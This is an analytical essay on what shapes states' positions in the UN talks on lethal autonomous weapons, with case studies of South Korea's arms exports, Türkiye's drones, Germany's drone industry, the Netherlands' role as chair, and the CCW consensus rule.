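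Exporters can also gain from rules. A company that sells to thirty armies would rather pass one agreed set of tests than thirty different ones. In March 2026 Belgium told the expert group that its defence industry and developers wanted guidance from states, because courts could hold manufacturers responsible for a weapon that went wrong. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Belgian delegate added that AI companies had made the same request at summits in Spain and India. Belgium wants a treaty and was reporting other people's views, so the companies' own submissions would be better evidence. A government acting for such exporters would probably press for common testing methods and care about which of its customers accept them.

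A government can also try to keep a product outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Evidence of this would be a proposal whose main effect is to exclude something its industry makes. Japan, India and Singapore came close to this when they worried that a broad definition might include guided missiles, although any army that owns such missiles would share that worry, whether or not its country makes them.

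Finally, companies that develop a weapon together have to satisfy both governments. If an American partner's software includes a mode that South Korean law forbids, the South Korean company must pay for a separate version or leave the project. Korean Air and the shipbuilder HD Hyundai both signed agreements in 2025 to work on uncrewed systems with Anduril, the American company that makes Australia's Ghost Shark. Contract terms that tie the smaller partner to the larger one's rules would be good evidence that joint projects influence a government's position. So would the smaller country changing its position soon after the larger one did. The influence may be limited, since Norway asked for a strong mandate to negotiate even though its company Kongsberg builds an air defence system with the American firm RTX.

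### What South Korea sells

South Korean companies signed arms export contracts worth about $17 billion in 2022, more than twice the previous year's total. New contracts fell to about $9.5 billion in 2024, but in August 2025 Poland ordered another $6.5 billion of tanks. Poland took nearly half of the arms that South Korea delivered between 2020 and 2024. Over those five years South Korea was the world's tenth-largest arms exporter, with about 2% of the global total.

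Most of the money from South Korea's arms sales comes from tanks, howitzers, rocket launchers and light combat aircraft. These all have crews, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would hardly affect them. The main exception is the Cheongung-II, an air defence missile that the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Iraq have ordered for more than $9 billion in total. Air defence batteries of this type often have an automatic mode. A two-tier treaty would probably allow that mode under conditions, since the targets are missiles and aircraft, but buyers might have to change how they use it. South Korea therefore has some sales to protect, but much less than the total suggests.

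The timing doesn't fit a commercial motive very well either, because South Korea's caution about new rules is older than its export boom. In March 2022, a few months before the first large Polish orders, it joined the United States and four other countries in proposing to restate existing law.

### An army that is running out of soldiers

The armed forces also have reason to want machines, because they are short of troops. South Korea had about 450,000 troops in July 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2019 and about 50,000 fewer than the defence ministry thinks it needs in peacetime. Because birth rates are very low, the number of young men available for conscription will keep falling. North Korea has more than a million troops.

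In September 2025 the ministry announced a plan to train half a million soldiers to operate drones. Hanwha Aerospace and Hyundai Rotem have competed to sell the army an uncrewed vehicle that can carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount a remotely controlled gun. Korean Air has shown a prototype of a stealthy uncrewed aircraft meant to fly beside crewed fighters, and the navy plans to pair its ships with uncrewed vessels. On 14 October 2026 the army announced that it had held an exercise combining soldiers with AI, robots and uncrewed vehicles, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in the Seoul weekly Hankyoreh 21.

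None of these programmes needs a machine that attacks without approval. But if they are meant to replace soldiers, one person will have to supervise several machines. Companies also benefit, because the army is their first customer and foreign buyers prefer weapons that the maker's own forces use. That makes it hard to tell the army's needs from the industry's interests.

The clauses that a government resists could help show whether its position comes from a shortage of soldiers or an interest in arms exports. An army short of soldiers would mainly resist limits on how it may use a weapon, such as a duty to supervise each attack. An exporter would also care about limits on making and transferring weapons. The expert group's June 2026 draft included a clause under which states would not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully. Hankyoreh 21 reports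 that the final text in September no longer contained this clause.

By the last morning of that week, only South Korea, Russia and the United States had spoken ten times or more, according to Automated Decision Research. If South Korea's delegates argued specifically against the transfer clause, that would be much stronger evidence of a commercial motive than the country's general statements.

### The gun on the border

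South Korea's best-known autonomous weapon is a sentry gun called the SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin unveiled in 2006. It combines a machine gun with cameras that detect people by day and night, and it can prompt an approaching person for a password. In 2010 the army tested two of them at a guard post in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas.

Accounts differ on whether the gun could fire by itself. Early reports described an automatic mode. When the trial began, a company spokesman told the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes that the gun could detect people automatically but could not shoot at them unless a soldier decided to fire. Both accounts may be right if the maker built the mode and the army kept it locked. It is also unclear how many of the guns stayed on the border after the trial.

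A locked automatic mode could matter under a treaty, because the definition that the expert group adopted in 2026 depends on what a system can do. It would probably include a sentry gun whose automatic mode the army never uses. The Red Cross's proposed ban would also apply, because the gun's purpose is to shoot people. Supporters can argue that the demilitarised zone is the best possible place for such a gun, since civilians stay out and anyone walking south is probably a soldier. But North Korean defectors also cross the zone on foot, and some of them are soldiers in uniform. If a man in uniform came forward with his hands up, a guard could hesitate, but a gun in automatic mode would hold fire only if its software recognised what he was doing.

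South Korea accepted this definition in September 2026 along with everyone else. That counts a little against the idea that it was trying to keep existing products out of the definition, although accepting a definition commits a state to nothing while the text attached to it creates no new duties.

Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, has sold a larger gun turret, the Super aEgis II, in the Middle East. One of its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire on its own, but that all the customers had asked for safeguards. The company added a password that an operator must enter before the gun will shoot. The customers may have been thinking about accidents rather than law, and one engineer's recollection is weak evidence about the whole market. Still, a company in that position would lose little from a treaty that required an operator's approval, and it would gain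 if the treaty made its competitors add the same step.

### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 the science university KAIST opened a research centre for defence AI with Hanwha Systems, part of the group that had bought Samsung Techwin. On 4 April more than fifty AI researchers from about thirty countries announced a boycott organised by Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

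The university's president, Shin Sung-chul, replied almost at once that it had no intention of developing such weapons, using nearly the same words as the researchers. The researchers called off the boycott on 9 April, the day the expert group began a session in Geneva.

The boycott worked because a university depends on foreign colleagues, but it bound only KAIST, and the centre stayed open. The centre's planned subjects included navigation for large uncrewed submarines and object tracking, which are useful in autonomous weapons and in many other things. The government's position in Geneva did not visibly change.

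Investors have put a different kind of pressure on Hanwha. It made cluster munitions for years, and some European funds, including Norway's state pension fund, refused to hold its shares because of this. Hanwha spun the business off in 2020, but South Korea has still not joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions. At least once, then, a large arms company had more reason to respect a weapons ban than its government did, which suggests that the industry is not always what holds the government back.

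### What Seoul has told the UN

In 2025 the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. South Korea replied that it would be "premature" to create legally binding rules before states shared an understanding of what responsible military AI was, and that talks should proceed step by step. It also warned that governance focused too heavily on risk could stifle innovation, and asked for companies to take part in the talks because they produce much of the innovation.

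This language is weak evidence that the government is looking after its arms makers, because governments speak the same way about civilian AI, and a country with a large electronics industry would do so even if it exported no weapons. The reply's support for testing and evaluation protocols and for formal accreditation of systems is slightly stronger evidence, since exporters would benefit if every buyer accepted the same tests, though armies that buy AI need such tests too.

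In its reply, South Korea warned that opaque systems, biased data, malfunctions and operators who trust a machine too much could each cause an unintended escalation. It also endorsed human control over all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Later that year it voted against the paragraph about technical failings in the resolution on AI in nuclear command. Its diplomats cannot have doubted that such failings exist, since the reply had listed them. The arms industry doesn't explain the vote either, because South Korea has no nuclear command system to build or sell. The American nuclear guarantee is a much more likely explanation.

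Seoul's main argument on autonomous weapons has been about where states should negotiate. In its November 2024 working paper, the Republic of Korea (2024) called the expert group the most appropriate forum and hoped that the consultations planned for New York would serve the group's mandate. A year later, the Republic of Korea (2025) urged the parties to finish that mandate "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". This looks like a reply to the 42 states that had declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations two months earlier.

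At the preparatory session of September 2026, South Korea stressed the importance of "bringing all major states into the process" to keep the work practical and effective, according to the United Nations transcript. It warned that separate efforts elsewhere would weaken the result, and asked for a mutually acceptable arrangement for future discussions. Unlike Mexico, New Zealand and the Philippines, it did not ask for a mandate to negotiate.

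North Korea has never joined the CCW, so keeping the talks there does not bring in the neighbour South Korea fears most. It does keep the United States, China and Russia involved, along with Israel and Türkiye, whose companies compete with South Korean ones. An exporter would worry about a treaty that restricted its own sales but not its competitors', so the argument about "major states" fits a commercial motive better than it fits a fear of the North. It fits the alliance with the United States just as well, because a country that plans to fight under an American general would also want the United States to accept the same rules.

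South Korea got more or less what it wanted in November. It was not among the seven states that had asked the Review Conference for negotiations, and it joined the consensus on the weaker mandate, which kept the talks in the CCW. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed that outcome to opposition from big arms producers, naming the United States, Russia and Israel. South Korea did not need to object because the larger producers' objections were enough to stop a treaty mandate.

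### Why host a summit?

South Korea is wary of a treaty but has put a lot of work into voluntary rules. It hosted the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, which drew 96 governments, according to Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. A South Korean official told reporters there that NATO, the United States and others already had principles, and that the organisers had looked for the "converging area" among them, Inquirer Plus reported.

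An exporter could benefit from such a text. South Korea is outside NATO, but its largest customer is a member, and NATO armies will judge South Korean systems by NATO's principles. If Seoul helps to write a wider text that agrees with those principles, its companies can meet one standard and sell almost anywhere. The link to exports is an inference. The official was explaining how the organisers drafted the text, and a host who wanted many signatures would be just as likely to choose common ground.

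Prestige is at least as plausible a motive. President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government hosted the summit, described his foreign policy aim as making South Korea a "global pivotal state", and a summit on a new technology suits that ambition. But under his successor and political opponent, Lee Jae Myung, South Korea has led the UN resolution on military AI with the Netherlands twice more. Nguyen (2026) reported on the government's news site, in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, that the First Committee adopted the latest version on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour. The new text provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. So the initiative was more than one president's project, and either a lasting interest or momentum within the foreign ministry could have kept it going.

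A foreign ministry that wants to be seen leading and a defence ministry that wants to sell weapons can both support a summit that restricts none, so the summit is weak evidence for either motive on its own.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also exempts AI used solely for national defence or security. The exemption need not be a favour to the arms industry, since the European Union's AI Act has a similar one that applies in Austria and Belgium, which have both campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Legislators may prefer to leave military AI to the defence ministry. South Korea's defence ministry created a committee on data and AI in 2024 as its highest decision-making body on the subject, and it has had a team for AI policy since 2025.

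### Contact is not lobbying

Companies have had access to the diplomacy. In December 2020, industry representatives took part for the first time in the disarmament conference that South Korea holds with the UN, where autonomous weapons were on the agenda, according to Asia Business Daily. At the A Coruña summit in 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and the UN human rights office met companies behind closed doors, then launched a voluntary framework for how companies should behave when making military AI (UNIDIR, 2026). Microsoft, Hitachi America and a Japanese defence technology foundation had collaborated on it.

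The participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so outsiders can't learn from the meeting which company wanted what. Neither event shows that a government changed its position afterwards. Direct evidence of lobbying might be a company's letter opposing a clause, the minutes of a meeting with the defence ministry before a Geneva session, or an official paper that gives lost sales as a reason for a vote. The evidence above about South Korea's exports and diplomacy includes nothing that direct. It shows that the government's position suits its arms makers, but that would also be true if the army or the alliance had determined the position.

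### Türkiye sells what a treaty would regulate

Türkiye is a better case for the industry explanation, because drones are a much larger part of its arms sales. Its defence exports passed $7 billion in 2024. Baykar has sold its Bayraktar TB2, a remotely piloted armed drone, to more than thirty countries. Another firm, STM, makes the Kargu, a small quadcopter that attacks by exploding at its target.

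In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2 and other such weapons against retreating troops in Libya the year before. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had killed someone that way. The chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, insisted that an operator had to choose the target.

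Turkish diplomats have objected to the kind of rule that would affect such a drone. The June 2026 draft would have required states to be able to sufficiently predict, trust, trace and explain how an autonomous weapon works. On 3 September Türkiye told the expert group that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for predictable weapons. The final report omitted all four requirements, according to Hankyoreh 21. Russia, India and Israel had also complained that some terms were unclear.

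A predictability rule could be expensive for a manufacturer, which would have to show how a drone with trained recognition software behaves in weather, terrain and clutter that were missing from its training data. A Turkish objection to such a rule therefore coincides with both commercial and military interests. Turkish forces used armed drones for years against Kurdish militants at home, in Iraq and in Syria, and a commander would not want to prove in advance how each one would behave.

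Protecting its drone exports did not require Türkiye to abstain in 2025 even on the paragraphs that the United States supported. A general dislike of singling out autonomous weapons explains the abstentions better, whether that dislike began in the defence ministry or with the companies.

In practice those two may be hard to tell apart. Selçuk Bayraktar, the chairman of Baykar, is President Erdoğan's son-in-law, and a company that close to the head of state would hardly need to lobby in a way that left a public record. The relationship makes influence plausible, but it doesn't show what, if anything, anyone asked for.

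Türkiye and South Korea both backed the A Coruña text and the 2025 military AI resolution. Neither text would stop an arms sale, and a seller's signature may reassure the buyer's parliament. South Korea also supported most of the 2025 text on autonomous weapons, while Türkiye supported none of it. We would expect this difference if the share of exports that a treaty would affect mattered more than the exports' total value.

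### Germany has drone makers and supports talks

Germany exports more arms than South Korea and Türkiye combined, and it has several fast-growing drone companies. Helsing, a Munich firm founded in 2021, has contracts to supply Ukraine with thousands of strike drones. Stark, founded in 2024, makes a similar weapon, and Quantum Systems makes reconnaissance drones. If drone makers turned their governments against restrictions, Germany should be among the sceptics by now.

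Germany joined the European two-tier proposal in 2022 and the paper on human control in 2025, and it endorsed the A Coruña text. Before the Review Conference, it worked with Belgium, France and Singapore on a paper setting out options for the next stage of the talks. In September 2026, its delegate told the other parties that Germany would have liked more in the expert group's report and looked forward to work on "a meaningful instrument", according to the United Nations transcript. Germany's support is milder than Belgium's. Its delegate did not call for a treaty in that speech, and Germany was not one of the seven states that proposed negotiations in November.

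One explanation is that a two-tier treaty would put little burden on these companies. Helsing says that a human operator keeps control of critical decisions when its drones attack. A rule requiring such control would mostly burden competitors whose systems lack it, and German companies may see the same advantage in legal clarity that Belgium described. If so, the industry is pushing German policy towards rules, or at least not away from them.

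Domestic politics offers another explanation for Germany's position. German politicians argued for about a decade over whether the armed forces should have armed drones, and parliament approved them only in 2022. The coalition that took office in 2021 had promised to work for an international ban on weapons entirely outside human control. Germany thus formed its position when it had almost no companies with strike drones to sell, and ministries may take years to notice a new commercial interest. If Helsing or Stark starts selling drones that search for their own targets in the next few years, and German diplomats then object to clauses that would restrict them, that would support the arms industry explanation better than South Korea's case does.

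## How a reputation for making rules shapes a position: the Netherlands

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits and wrote the UN resolution on military AI together. The Netherlands also chaired the CCW expert group for three years. All of this takes money and diplomats' time. An alliance, a hostile neighbour or an arms industry can give a government reasons to resist a rule, but none of them explains why it would volunteer to write rules for everyone else. A common explanation is that some smaller states seek a reputation for making rules because it benefits them.

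### How a new standard spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity and divides a norm's life into three stages.

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a new norm begins with norm entrepreneurs, people or groups who think an accepted practice is wrong and try to persuade governments to change it. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, the Swiss businessman who helped found the Red Cross after seeing thousands of wounded men left on the battlefield at Solferino in 1859. Once enough states agree, others follow quickly in a stage called the cascade. These later states may join without being persuaded, because their leaders want other governments and their own citizens to think well of them. In the last stage the norm becomes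 routine, and officers and lawyers apply it without arguing about it.

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. It also matters which states adopt it, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states. A country that had never made or used landmines was not critical to a ban on them. France and Britain both produced mines, so their decisions to support the ban in mid-1997 probably helped to set off the cascade later that year.

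The 76 states that were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons by September 2026 make up 39% of the UN's members, past the one-third mark. They include some arms producers, such as France and Germany, which were among the first 42 (Article 36, *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*). But a state that is ready to negotiate a norm has not yet adopted it, and the United States, Russia and Israel are surely critical to this one.

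### What a smaller state gains by leading

Finnemore and Sikkink thought that norm entrepreneurs act mainly from conviction, but a government can also benefit from promoting a norm it believes in. The chair of a negotiation writes the draft that the others debate, which gives the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, more influence over the wording than its army or economy would. Hosting also gives Dutch officials time with senior American and Chinese officials who would otherwise have little reason to visit.

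Taking the lead on rules can also win approval at home. The Dutch constitution requires the government to promote the development of the international legal order, and The Hague is home to the International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court. Many Dutch voters expect a foreign minister to take steps such as announcing a conference in The Hague on the laws of war.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government backs a rule for the reputation or out of conviction, but the two motives should lead to somewhat different behaviour. A government that mainly wants the reputation will put its effort into visible work that requires little sacrifice, such as hosting and chairing. One that believes in the rule should also accept limits that put its own forces at some disadvantage, and should go ahead when its main ally objects.

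### How Canada and Norway did it

Canada passed both tests on landmines. The CCW's parties had reviewed their protocol on mines in 1995 and 1996, but they needed consensus and agreed only on tighter restrictions. In October 1996 Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return by December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated.

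Austria supplied a draft treaty. States already committed to a ban met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States joined the talks late and asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea and a longer transition period. The other states refused, and the United States withdrew. More than 120 states signed the treaty in Ottawa that December. By then Canada had destroyed nearly all its own mines.

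Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions. In November 2006 the CCW's parties failed to agree on negotiating a ban, and the Norwegian foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced talks outside the convention. In February 2007, 49 governments met in Oslo, and all but Japan, Poland and Romania committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. The United States stayed away, but its allies won the clause on joint operations. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin. Britain had wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions but agreed in the last days of the conference to give them up.

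Canada and Norway each set a deadline for a treaty, allowed only governments that accepted its aim to participate fully, and did not let any one state block the rest. They accepted that the United States, Russia and China would not join. Norway is now pressing for negotiations on autonomous weapons, while Canada is more cautious.

### The advice of 2015 and 2021

Dutch policy on autonomous weapons began with lawyers and foreign policy advisers, well before the country hosted any summits. In 2015 the government asked two of its standing advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, for advice on such weapons. Their joint report, *Autonomous weapon systems: the need for meaningful human control* (2015), placed human control in the "wider loop". Under this approach, an officer need not approve each shot if people have chosen the target criteria and decided to use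 the weapon in a particular place, knowing what it will do there.

The Dutch navy already had such a weapon, the Goalkeeper gun, which a Dutch company developed. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it can detect, track and shoot down an incoming missile by itself. The idea of a wider loop let the government insist on human control without giving up the gun.

The advisers thought a moratorium on autonomous weapons was neither desirable nor feasible. In 2016 the government agreed with them on the moratorium and on human control, and it ruled out developing fully autonomous weapons, over which people would have no control.

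*Autonomous weapon systems: the importance of regulation and investment* (2021), by the same two bodies, went further. It recommended that the Netherlands work for a new CCW protocol that would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones, and that it invest in the latter so that its forces would not fall behind. The government accepted the main points of this advice in 2022. That July it joined six other European states in the two-tier proposal, whose second tier called for appropriate human control, clear human responsibility and measures to reduce risk.

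These reports are the best evidence of Dutch conviction, because the government took its position years before it could earn any credit for leading. The Dutch gave up fairly little by taking it, though. Few commanders want a weapon nobody can control, as Australia has argued in opposing a ban, and the weapons the Dutch forces did want fell into the second tier.

### Summits and a commission

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first REAIM summit in The Hague. It was open to governments that opposed a treaty as well as those that wanted one. Unlike in Axworthy's format, participants did not have to accept an aim beforehand or produce a rule by a set date. This allowed the United States and China to endorse the same text.

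At the summit the Dutch government also launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a group of independent experts. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it, and a think tank in The Hague ran its secretariat. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), argued that armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into AI systems from the start, and it proposed a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

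The commission published its report in September 2025. On 31 October the Netherlands, like most of NATO, abstained on Mexico's non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Dutch government did not have to agree with the experts it had brought together, but the advice it had paid for went further than it was willing to go in a vote on the subject where a vote could displease Washington most.

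The summits also reached countries that rarely take part in talks on weapons. UNIDIR designed and ran the series' regional consultations in 2025, and Kenya hosted the African ones in 2024 and 2025. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, this work belongs to the early stage of a norm's life cycle, before most governments have a position to defend.

### Three years of drafts

The CCW's parties gave the expert group a new mandate in 2023, and In den Bosch chaired the group for 30 days of formal meetings and many informal ones between 2024 and 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, he told the parties in September 2026 that at the second session of 2024 he had proposed a "rolling text", a single document combining states' proposals. Delegations commented on it, he revised it, and they commented again. They accepted each passage only provisionally, pending agreement on the whole text.

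The method made states argue over the wording of a text instead of their general positions. It also let a determined minority remove a sentence, because the group could adopt nothing without their agreement. An early removal was a ban on using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, which was in the draft of 8 November 2024 according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The ban was close to the first tier of the proposal that the Netherlands had signed in 2022. By December 2025 the draft described such control as "needed" to comply with the law and listed measures that states "should" take to ensure it, but it no longer included the separate ban, so the chair's text had moved away from what his own government had proposed.

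Some changes widened the text. In the December draft, a weapon counted as lethal even if an armed force used it only to injure people or damage objects. In den Bosch told observers in January 2026 that he had deleted a definition of "lethal". He said he had also restored "identify" to the list of a weapon's functions and added a sentence to keep that word from narrowing which weapons the text covers.

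Acheson reports that some observers were unhappy with other passages. The December draft said that states should not make, acquire or transfer weapons that no one could use lawfully, but it allowed them to keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair had taken that exception from the cluster munitions treaty, and one participant replied that he had left out the reporting duties the treaty attaches to it. Others wanted earlier language on predictability and reliability restored, and it was back by July.

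The chair issued two more drafts in the last week, suggestions on the definition on 31 August and a revised report on 3 September (UNODA, 2026). When he presented the revised report, In den Bosch said he had removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. Some delegations would not accept "shall", he said, because it sounded like a treaty. Using "should" instead would have weakened duties that states already had. He left the subject to any future negotiations.

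Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted this deletion. Belgium said the revised paragraphs were "far from" perfect but acceptable, and warned that the group could not dilute them further. Switzerland described the draft as the minimum it could work with.

### The text of 4 September

The draft lost more text over the next day and a half. On Thursday evening In den Bosch moved discussion of the central paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting, and the group held no formal session on Friday morning. That afternoon he proposed stopping the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group finished in the early hours of 5 September, although the report is dated 4 September.

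The adopted text contains a definition, a list of prohibited weapons and uses, a requirement for human control, and measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility. The prohibitions cover weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The text has no legal force, and the group's first recommendation was that the Review Conference endorse it "without prejudice" to later discussions. A few days after the text was adopted, France confirmed the two-tier approach to the parties.

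The wording on human control is weaker than it looks. The December draft required "human judgement and control". In den Bosch, the United States and Türkiye both referred to the requirement in the final text as "control and human judgement", an order in which "human" describes only the judgement. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly", which could include a commander whose part in an attack ended hours earlier. Human Rights Watch still counts the requirement among the text's strengths.

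The table follows seven provisions through the last three stages. It draws on the draft by the GGE on LAWS, the ICRC's analysis of the July version, and what delegations and campaigners said about the result.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human judgement and control over use | Yes | Yes | Yes, reworded |
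| Use limited to military objects | Yes | No | No |
| No making or transfer of unlawful weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | No | Yes | No |
| People must authorise major changes to a weapon's mission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on weapons that target people | No | No | No |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists further cuts. The final text no longer refers to the design and development of weapons or to ethical considerations, and it covers only humanitarian law, where an earlier version covered all international law. The last change matters outside war because the ICRC had warned that police forces might also acquire weapons that target people, and human rights law, which is much stricter about the use of force, would govern their use there.

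The clause on changes to a weapon's mission seems to have survived until the final hours. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record on Friday afternoon that, in its understanding, the clause did not prevent a weapon from acting on its own within limits a person had set beforehand.

### Who asked for the cuts?

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and "their allies" of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune. The decisive bargaining took place in informal meetings, so the public record can only show whether the accusation fits what governments said in the formal ones.

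It fits the United States and Russia fairly well. On 3 September the United States told the group that the text had to distinguish carefully between what the law already required and what it did not, and that delegations were party to different treaties. That concern would be a reason to narrow the references to international law and remove terms such as "explainability", which are not part of humanitarian law. Russia has said that each state should decide what form human control takes, so it would also have had reason to object to detailed measures. But Türkiye, India and Israel had also criticised parts of the draft, so the cuts were not made only to win American and Russian consent.

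The accusation against the allies is much weaker. On 3 September the chair asked for first reactions to a draft that still contained most of the clauses that were later cut. South Korea was ready to accept the text and said the group had "reached our destination". Canada could accept it "as presented", and Australia and Japan were broadly supportive, according to the United Nations transcript. Belgium and France could also accept it. None of the six said publicly that it needed the last round of cuts.

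They gave up little by accepting the text, because it would not bind anyone. Even so, it was stronger than the one the group adopted, and allied governments were willing to accept it without going further.

### Where Dutch leadership stops

The Netherlands has been least willing to lead on nuclear weapons. In 2016 a citizens' petition with more than 40,000 signatures, organised with help from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, forced a parliamentary debate on a nuclear ban. Parliament then pressed the government to take part in the 2017 UN negotiations, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty and the Netherlands cast the only vote against. Its delegation said the treaty conflicted with Dutch obligations to NATO, had inadequate verification provisions and could weaken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

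Domestic approval led the Netherlands to send diplomats to the talks but did not change their vote. The case also shows that taking part in talks can be a way to satisfy parliament.

On other weapons, the Netherlands has preferred forums that the United States can join. The CCW and the REAIM summits both admit opponents of a treaty, while Canada and Norway started their negotiations with the supporters. But after the United States turned against the UN resolution on military AI in 2025, the Netherlands brought the text back the following year. The government seems to want Washington in the process but does not need its approval for each step.

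Chairing the expert group limited what the Netherlands could say. During the last year of the talks, the Dutch chair, In den Bosch, promised to "adhere strictly to the mandate" and said he did not plan to include recommendations or discuss what should happen after September, according to the United Nations transcript. The final report did contain two recommendations, but both were procedural: that states endorse the text and that they decide by consensus how to continue. He told Reuters in March that the Secretary-General's target of a treaty by the end of 2026 would realistically be missed and that it lay outside the group's remit, Al-Monitor reported.

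If the Dutch chair had campaigned for a treaty, he would have lost the confidence of the United States, Russia and India, all of which thanked him warmly at the end. So for three years the Dutch government could not argue freely for the protocol that its advisers had recommended in 2021. Other governments pushed for it instead. Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, named Brazil, Ireland and Norway as the leaders of the effort to start negotiations in November.

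The Netherlands got credit for the agreement. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that the government called it a significant breakthrough, and that diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in more than ten years. Ministers claim credit for most agreements, so this doesn't show that they took on the chair to get it.

### Does convening advance rules or replace them?

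Supporters of the Dutch approach can cite the chair's draft, which combined proposals from states on different sides. Fourteen CCW parties had submitted a draft protocol in 2023, but it came from governments that wanted a treaty. Governments could then say they would negotiate on the basis of the chair's text, and the number that did so nearly doubled in a year. Human Rights Watch sharply criticizes the cuts but still considers the adopted version a sufficient foundation for negotiations. A definition that the United States, Russia and China agree on would also be useful to states that later wrote a treaty without them.

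The summits have also had some practical effect, since Australia's defence department wrote its AI policy partly to carry out their texts. This fits Finnemore and Sikkink's account of a norm becoming part of an organisation's routine, which can happen without a treaty.

Critics answer that meetings can take the place of decisions. A government that doesn't want a treaty can endorse principles, send a minister and tell its parliament that it is working on the problem. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots called further discussion in search of consensus "not enough", and worried that a narrow focus on legal compliance was pushing aside the broader case for meaningful human control. Austria and Switzerland, which had both praised the chair, told the parties in September that another round of talks without a mandate to negotiate would not be enough.

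The November outcome supports the critics more than the Dutch. The September concessions won American and Russian consent to a text but not a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and JURIST attributed that failure to the two countries' opposition. Supporters of the Dutch approach can still reply that without the concessions the group would probably have adopted nothing, and the Review Conference would have had no text to build on.

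Whether the summits on military AI are displacing a treaty depends partly on the subject. Nobody has drafted a treaty on software that recommends targets to a human officer, so the summits are not displacing one there. On autonomous weapons, a majority of the CCW's parties were ready to negotiate, and armies can keep buying weapons without new limits while talks continue. The Netherlands no longer has to stay neutral as chair, so during the two years of talks that the conference has approved, it can say openly whether it still wants the binding protocol its advisers proposed.

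## How the consensus rule affects what states are willing to support

The CCW's expert group will work on autonomous weapons for two more years, and any of the convention's 128 parties can still block an agreement. Governments know this when they argue there for or against a treaty, so their public positions are weaker evidence of what they would accept than the same positions would be in a body that decides by majority.

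### Why support can be cheap

Suppose a treaty on autonomous weapons would greatly disadvantage a country's armed forces, but its foreign minister would win some approval at home by calling for one. If Russia is almost certain to block the treaty under the consensus rule, the minister's speech is very unlikely to help bring it about, so the defence ministry has little reason to stop the minister. The ministry would object if the treaty were decided by majority vote, because Russia could not block it alone.

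A government can also call for negotiations, take part in them and then decide not to join the resulting protocol, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

The consensus rule hides reluctance too, since a government can leave the objecting to others, as South Korea could in November 2026.

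Many allies insist that the talks stay in the CCW because the United States, Russia and China belong to it. A government could make this argument for either of two reasons, and its speeches would not show which. It may think a treaty without those three would do little good, or it may not want a treaty and expect them to use the consensus rule to block one.

Even the states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025 limited their offer. Automated Decision Research quotes them as ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW", which does not commit them to negotiating elsewhere. WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, reported that their number grew from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states and others joined. Some thirty governments adopted the position in a week, so it probably has few drawbacks for them, although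 many may have held it for years and only needed someone to collect the names.

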